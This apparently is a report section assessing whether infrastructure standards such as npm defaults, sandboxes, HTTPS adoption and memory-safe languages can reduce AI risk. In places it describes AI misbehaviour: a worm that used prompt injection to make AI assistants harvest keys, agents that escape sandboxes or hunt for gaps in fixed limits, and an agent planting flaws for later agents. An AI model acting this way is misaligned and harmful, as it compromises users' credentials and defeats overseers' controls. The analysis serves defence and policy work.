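When Nelson proposed Rust's AI policy in April, the proposal ruled out four subjects in the discussion below it:

- the long-term social or economic impact of LLMs
- their environmental impact
- the copyright status of their output
- moral judgements about people who use them

jyn514 (2026), in *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust*, which Nelson posted under a GitHub username, explains that these subjects were important but that this was the wrong place for them. The original wording was blunter. DeVault (2026), in *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust*, a blog post with the same title, quoted it in May: "No comment on this PR may mention the following topics".

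Rust project members had already exchanged more than 3,000 messages about AI without agreeing. Reviewers needed a published rule, and because Rust decides by consensus, a disagreement about the climate could have blocked a disclosure rule. Even with the restriction, moderators briefly locked the discussion in May as "too heated".

Some people who wanted strict limits on AI also accepted the restriction. One of them, clarfonthey, wrote that any guidance would be better than the existing confusion. In *Project-wide LLM policy* (2026), a separate proposal for the whole project, clarfonthey similarly asked people to suggest specific changes to the text instead of simply stating their views on LLMs. One objector to the restriction replied that refusing to talk about an obvious problem doesn't make it disappear.

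The restriction seems reasonable for a discussion about reviewing code. Rust members could continue the wider argument on Zulip, the project's chat service, and the proposal included a link to a separate thread on ethics. But outsiders couldn't open the proposal's Zulip links. There seems to have been no public forum where an argument about AI's long-term effects on society could have changed the decision.

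The Rust Project's adopted *LLM Usage Policy* addresses one long-term effect on Rust itself. If LLMs created more than half of the changes merged in a six-week period, Rust will stop merging LLM-created changes for at least ten days. The Leadership Council can also dissolve the policy if someone shows that it is actively harming the project, but evidence of harm to people outside Rust wouldn't meet that condition.

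Rust may eventually get a better forum. The Rust Project's *Program management update* (2026) describes a proposed committee of four or five people with differing views on AI. They would write the AI policy for the whole project. Members were still discussing the idea in July. The committee could consider AI's wider effects, but its job would be to decide how people use AI in Rust.

### Whether security engineers are enough

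Security engineers may already represent most of the concerns that an AI safety specialist would bring. An attacker trying to cause a disaster with coding agents would probably exploit stolen credentials, injected instructions or weak sandboxes, and security engineers work on all of these.

Browser engineers also started early, holding a W3C session on agent security three months before Chrome's preview. One participant called confirmation fatigue "the single biggest problem" with keeping a person in the loop. Another was encouraged by research suggesting that defences inside the model are unlikely to be robust enough, because it supported using fixed controls instead of endlessly countering new attacks (W3C). Fixed controls work whatever the cause of the bad behaviour. A browser that confines an agent to two websites blocks a visit to a third, whether an attacker planned the visit or the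 agent's training led it to try.

But the engineers doubted that they could do much about an agent that is itself hostile. One participant wasn't sure that anyone could design web features to protect people from an "evil agent". At the IETF, the draft charter excluded agents' behaviour. Each body had good reasons to leave the problem to someone else, but together their decisions leave it mostly to the companies that train the agents.

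Those companies, or companies that sell products built on their models, also employ many of the engineers who take part in standards bodies. Several engineers at Google have argued for stronger limits on what an agent may do. It is probably harder for them to argue that the company should postpone a feature until someone has studied what happens when millions of agents use it.

An AI safety specialist could help most with cases a normal security review might leave out, such as an agent looking for ways around its limits, or many copies of an agent failing in the same way at the same time. The TAG's planned document on agents that browse the web could cover these cases, although the TAG has so far listed only security, privacy and delegation as the document's topics.

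## Whether infrastructure standards can reduce risk from AI

Some researchers who study risks from AI want engineers to put more effort into rules outside the AI system. An infrastructure standard would deserve more effort if it could reduce a serious risk, the people who control the software could realistically adopt it, and few people were already working on it. A protocol reduces no risk unless someone implements it, and security engineers may not need help with changes they are already making.

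### Protection that doesn't depend on the model

Much AI safety research tries to change how an AI system behaves, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) compares this to driver training. Roads also have traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which affect badly trained drivers too. The paper proposes similar "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems that link an agent's actions to a responsible person, shape how it interacts with others, and detect and repair harm.

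A default in a widely used tool can reach the users of every AI model. When npm 12 blocks an install script, it does so whether the command came from a person, Claude or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. GitHub didn't need any AI developer's agreement to make this change. An AI company can train its own models to install packages carefully, but not a competitor's, and if it publishes a model's weights, other people can train that caution out.

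Chan and colleagues make a related point about agents that people run on their own computers. No company sits between such an agent and the outside world, so the services it contacts may be the only ones able to report a problem.

A default protects only people who use the tool and don't change the setting. An agent can approve a blocked script itself, and someone who wants to cause harm can use an older version of npm. Defaults therefore protect potential victims more than they restrain attackers.

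In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) made an early argument for more work on standards. International bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, but the leading AI research organisations were "conspicuously absent" from work on AI standards, and Cihon wanted them to join. The proposal mainly concerned formal standards for AI products and for how companies develop AI, so it only partly supports work on package managers and browsers.

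Cihon mentioned software that becomes a standard through use, such as the machine-learning library PyTorch, but noted that the groups behind it had no experience monitoring and enforcing standards worldwide. Package registries are an exception, because they can refuse an upload wherever it comes from.

AI safety researchers now take seriously the idea that infrastructure standards can reduce risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes infrastructure for agents among its priorities and describes it as increasingly important for security and monitoring. Its inclusion reflects a judgement about what to study and does not show that any particular standard works. The best evidence on whether standards work comes from two earlier changes unrelated to AI agents.

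### The spread of encrypted web traffic

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. Netscape introduced it in about 1994, but *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that browsers still loaded 55–70% of pages without it in 2015.

Cost and inconvenience were major reasons many websites did not encrypt their connections. To do so, a site needs a certificate, a signed file that links its name to an encryption key. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and they failed to renew about 20% of certificates in time.

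Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, issues free certificates. A program on the website's server uses a protocol called ACME to prove that it controls the site's name, and then to obtain and renew the certificate automatically. The service had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019, and the organisation behind it had 13 full-time staff that May.

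According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), the share of Chrome page loads that used HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. The rise in Firefox was smaller. The Internet Security Research Group (2025), which runs Let's Encrypt, says the global figure rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and has stayed there.

Free certificates weren't the only cause. Felt, Barnes and colleagues, in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, describe several other efforts:

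- Google made HTTPS a minor factor in its search rankings.
- The White House required it for federal websites.
- In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to type passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages.

Many large sites had also switched to HTTPS after the public learned of widespread surveillance and tampering. Nobody can cleanly separate these causes, and people who built Let's Encrypt wrote much of the published account of it. Most likely, browser makers and others gave sites a reason to switch, and free certificates made it possible for small sites to do so.

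The IETF published ACME as a standard only in 2019, when Let's Encrypt was already the world's largest certificate issuer, but the review was still useful. Researchers who formally analysed the protocol found weaknesses in how it authenticated requests, IETF reviewers found privacy problems, and the second version fixed both. Independent reviewers could do the same for WebMCP even if Google ships it first, provided Google is willing to change it afterwards.

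Browser makers are still dealing with the last few per cent of connections that are insecure. On 21 October 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced that Chrome now asks all users for permission by default before making such a connection. The old "Not Secure" label was easy to miss, and it appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data. Chrome could interrupt people because insecure sites had become rare. In an earlier trial, the typical user saw less than one warning a week, according to Thompson and colleagues. Sandboxes can likewise make an agent's permission prompts rare enough to be worth reading.

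HTTPS protects the connection but doesn't show that a site is trustworthy. Aas and colleagues list phishing among the problems that Let's Encrypt hasn't solved, since a fake login page can have a valid certificate. Similarly, trusted publishing doesn't show that a package is safe. In the TanStack attack, malicious packages carried genuine provenance.

### The fall in Android's memory-safety flaws

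Google controls most of Android's development, so it could change the languages its programmers use without waiting for a standards body. Around 2019 it began to favour memory-safe languages for new code, because memory-safety flaws were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. Google (2024) reports that these flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

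Google left most of the old code in place. This worked because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and people gradually find and fix the older ones. Google models this as exponential decay. If a flaw survives for L years on average, the share left after t years is e^(−t/L). With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, about 14% remain after five years, so new code has roughly 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software, it has 3.4 times as many. Once programmers stop adding new memory-safety flaws, the total falls even if nobody rewrites the old code.

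Google's programmers also had a practical reason to keep using Rust. It seemed to save them work, which makes a safer rule much easier to keep. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in review. Google reversed medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as their C++ counterparts. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and some of the difference may come from teams choosing Rust for parts of the system that suited it.

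Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has more than a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code has had historically. The exact ratio is very uncertain because the Rust figure is based on a single flaw, which Google caught before release.

The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the falling percentage doesn't just reflect growth in other kinds of flaw. Android still has many vulnerabilities. Its November 2026 updates fixed more than 200, including a critical one that attackers could exploit without the user doing anything (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

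Coding agents could speed up or slow down the move to memory-safe languages. They write a growing share of new code, so an agent that normally chooses a memory-safe language would have an effect similar to Google's policy, but across many companies. But an agent that copies unsafe C++ from its training data would add flaws faster than people did.

### Whether the changes could come in time

Encrypted traffic and Android's code each took five or six years to change substantially, and HTTPS had already existed for two decades. Coding agents are spreading much faster. Their share of GitHub's pull requests more than doubled in six months.

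One company can change a default much faster. npm began blocking install scripts about a month after its developers accepted a proposal to do so, although they had rejected a similar one five years earlier. Optional protections spread more slowly. More than two years after PyPI introduced trusted publishing, maintainers used it for only about a fifth of file uploads.

Some standards, such as sandboxing, make a developer safer even if nobody else adopts them. Chan and colleagues also give the example of tools for supervising agents and undoing their actions. They contrast these with agent IDs, which are useful only if other people's systems recognise them.

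Standards that need wide adoption to be useful can spread slowly. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which internet addresses they can reach, but other networks can't verify these claims. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. Network operators have still been slow to adopt a version with verification, because an operator gains little until enough others switch. Audit records that follow a task from one AI agent to another could spread slowly for the same reason.

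Companies may also have reasons not to adopt a standard, or to adopt one that suits them. Chan and colleagues suggest that an AI company might not want to let users restrict profitable activities, such as buying things or viewing advertisements. A dominant company could refuse to recognise a competitor's agent IDs. Companies could also sell "verified agent" badges that are expensive but don't make anyone safer. The certificate industry charged more for certificates that involved checking a company's legal identity, but users didn't notice or understand the difference, and by 2019 the main browsers had stopped displaying these certificates differently or planned to.

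Governments can encourage adoption, as the White House did with HTTPS. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* explains that standards are usually voluntary and industry-led, but that governments often step in when they affect health, safety or wider social issues. Brookings (2024) reports that the United States, China and the EU all regard standards as critical to their AI strategies, but warns that governments can damage the research-driven process that makes standards useful. A government that wanted quick results could require sandboxes and trusted publishing in the software it buys, since both already exist.

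Adoption therefore seems realistic for defaults that one vendor controls and for tools that help their first users. It is much less certain for new protocols that many competing companies have to implement.

### Whether attackers just move elsewhere

Intel 471, a threat-intelligence company, reviewed attacks on software development between September 2025 and June 2026. It expected the registries' new rules to make stolen long-lived tokens and install scripts less reliable for attackers, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026). It also found that attackers were already using other methods:

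- In February a worm added malicious MCP servers to the settings of Claude Desktop and two AI code editors. It used prompt injection to make the AI assistants collect keys and publishing tokens.
- In May attackers compromised the npm package node-ipc with code that ran only when an application loaded the package, so it didn't need an install script.
- In June attackers hid a task in npm packages that ran when a developer opened the package's folder as a trusted project in VS Code, a popular code editor.
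- Also in June, a campaign called IronWorm abused trusted publishing to gain publishing rights without a long-lived token.

These attacks show that blocking one route doesn't stop a determined attacker. The review ended before npm 12 came out, so the attacks aren't evidence that the new rules failed. The node-ipc attackers avoided install scripts while npm still ran them by default, so they can't have been reacting to a rule already in force. Attackers seem to have been trying several methods at once, perhaps some because they expected stricter rules.

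A rule can also reduce harm when attackers switch methods, if the new method reaches fewer people or takes more work. For example, far more developers install a package than open its folder as a trusted project. To find out whether npm 12 helped, researchers would have to compare how many machines each attack infected before and after July. Counting attacks wouldn't be enough, because an attacker might need ten attempts to do the damage that one used to do.

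Other developments may lead to more attempted attacks. In May the criminal group TeamPCP published Shai-Hulud's code and helped set up a contest with a prize of roughly $1,000 for the largest package compromise. In June someone released the source code of a related toolkit. Intel 471's *Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) doesn't predict an "avalanche of copycats", because using these tools well still takes a lot of knowledge about publishing and build systems. That forecast may be too optimistic, since a capable coding agent could supply much of that knowledge.

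Google's threat researchers say that attacks through open-source packages typically need much less planning and fewer resources than traditional supply-chain attacks. Registries can make these attacks harder to carry out against all their users at once, which individual companies can't do.

### Defences that assume few software flaws

Sandboxes, browser limits and separate user accounts work only if the software that enforces them has no flaw an attacker can find. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent OpenAI models, working without human help, could take over a hardened test network that nobody was actively defending. An agent with that ability might escape a sandbox that would reliably contain a weaker agent.

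This makes it risky to rely on a sandbox alone, though sandboxes are still useful. An agent that escapes its sandbox can't steal a publishing token from the computer if the token isn't stored there. A code host can also block the agent's account from deleting projects, and the agent doesn't control the machine that enforces this restriction. Human defenders, whom the test left out, might also notice an attack in time to interrupt it.

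Quick updates also matter more. If AI models can turn a published fix into a working attack within hours, projects have a stronger reason to exempt security fixes from any waiting period.

AI also helps the people who defend software. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Defenders benefit mainly from finding flaws, although a working exploit can help convince a maintainer that a flaw is serious.

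Glasswing is therefore reasonable evidence that defenders can get early access to a powerful model, but weaker evidence that this makes most software safer. The selected organisations had about two months before Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. A large company can fix many flaws in that time, but a volunteer maintainer with hundreds of unread AI-written bug reports probably can't. Users are protected only after someone reviews a fix, publishes it and delivers it to their machines. Package registries and automatic updates handle delivery, so better rules for them would bring fixes for AI-discovered flaws to more people.

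### Four risks compared

The likely benefits in the table are judgements based on the evidence above and in earlier sections, since nobody has measured them directly.

| Risk | What standards can do | What gets past them | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain attack | Make credentials harder to steal, delay or block malicious releases, limit what installed code can reach | Compromised build systems, malware in ordinary code, patient attackers | Large |
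| Criminal misuse of AI | Leave potential victims with fewer flaws and deliver fixes sooner | Criminals running models on their own machines; old software that nobody updates | Moderate, and slow for old systems |
| Agent error | Restrict files and accounts, ask before serious actions, make actions reversible | Wrong actions within the agent's permissions; harm that nobody can undo | Large for accidents outside the task, small for mistakes within it |
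| Agent pursuing goals its users did not set | Apply fixed limits and keep records the agent can't alter | Flaws in the limits, settings the agent can change, people it persuades | Useful now, less certain as agents improve |

The evidence that standards can reduce risk is strongest for supply-chain attacks, because researchers can test a proposed rule against real cases, as Santos-Grueiro did with waiting periods. Preventing these attacks also protects people other than developers, since one compromised package can reach the customers of thousands of companies.

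Standards do almost nothing to restrain criminals who misuse AI models, because a criminal has no reason to install a sandbox or give an agent an honest identity. The benefit comes from better protection for potential victims, so it depends on how quickly they replace weak software. Hospitals and power companies often run systems that are many years old, and writing new code in Rust won't help them much until they replace those systems.

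An agent can cause harm without exceeding its permissions. Suppose a company lets an agent update prices in its online shop, and the agent misreads a spreadsheet and cuts every price by 90%. The agent is using the right account, staying inside its sandbox and holding a valid token. A limit on the size of price changes would stop the error, but the company has to set that limit because a general standard can't specify what a sensible price is.

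A standard could make an agent's changes easier to reverse. Chan and colleagues compare such rollbacks to the way banks cancel fraudulent payments. They warn that people may supervise agents less carefully if someone else bears the cost of undoing mistakes. Rollbacks also can't undo some harms, such as the exposure of a customer list that an agent has posted publicly.

Fixed limits also apply to an agent pursuing its own goals. But an agent trying to get around them will keep looking for gaps, and the test network result suggests that the best models are good at finding gaps.

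Coding agents also write some of the software that enforces limits on agents. An agent working on an operating system or a package manager could add a subtle flaw for a later agent to exploit. Reviewers might catch it, but they are already short of time. Machine-checked proofs would help for small, critical components, if people write and protect the specifications.

The most capable agents may also be working inside the companies that build them, on computers those companies control. Package managers and operating systems have the same defaults there as elsewhere, but the company can change them. If a company's own agents are the main danger, its internal security matters more than a W3C specification.

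### The effort going into AI-specific standards

Nobody seems to have counted the people or money devoted to either infrastructure standards or AI-specific standards, but formal work on AI standards has had official support for years. In 2019, Cihon described ISO, which also publishes the C++ standard, as focusing on market efficiency, and the engineering association IEEE as focusing on ethics. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) used the same description and argued that it was often unclear which standards would make the most advanced AI safer.

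The largest current effort to reduce AI risk through standards may be the one supporting the EU's AI Act. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. If the Commission accepts them, a company that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. This gives companies a much stronger reason to comply than most infrastructure standards offer. But the work has been slow, and in July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

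AI Act standards and infrastructure standards cover different things. An AI Act standard can require the maker of a hiring system to test it for errors and let a person overrule it, which npm can't do. But npm's defaults apply even to an agent built by a student at home or by a company that has never heard of the AI Act. The two kinds of standard could also support each other. If the Act requires a company to keep records of what its system did, the IETF's proposed audit formats could make those records usable by other companies.

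GitHub, PyPI, the Rust project and many security companies already work on registry security, and criminal attacks give them a constant reason to continue. More money could still pay for maintainers and for moving projects to existing protections, but an AI safety specialist who joined this work would probably add little that security engineers don't already know.

Work on harmful behaviour by agents themselves looks more neglected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying such behaviour as less mature. In 2025 Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting programmes for AI collected information only from people, not from agents that encounter other agents misbehaving. Some civil-society groups accepted a broad range of reports, but governments and companies had not committed to responding.

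PyPI's malware reporting is a useful model because staff can quarantine a suspicious project within hours. A similar service for agents would need the power to suspend an agent's credentials and a way to deal with convincing false reports written by AI. It would also need permanent staff to judge whether an agent had done harm. Let's Encrypt, by contrast, served much of the web with 13 people because software could check every certificate request.
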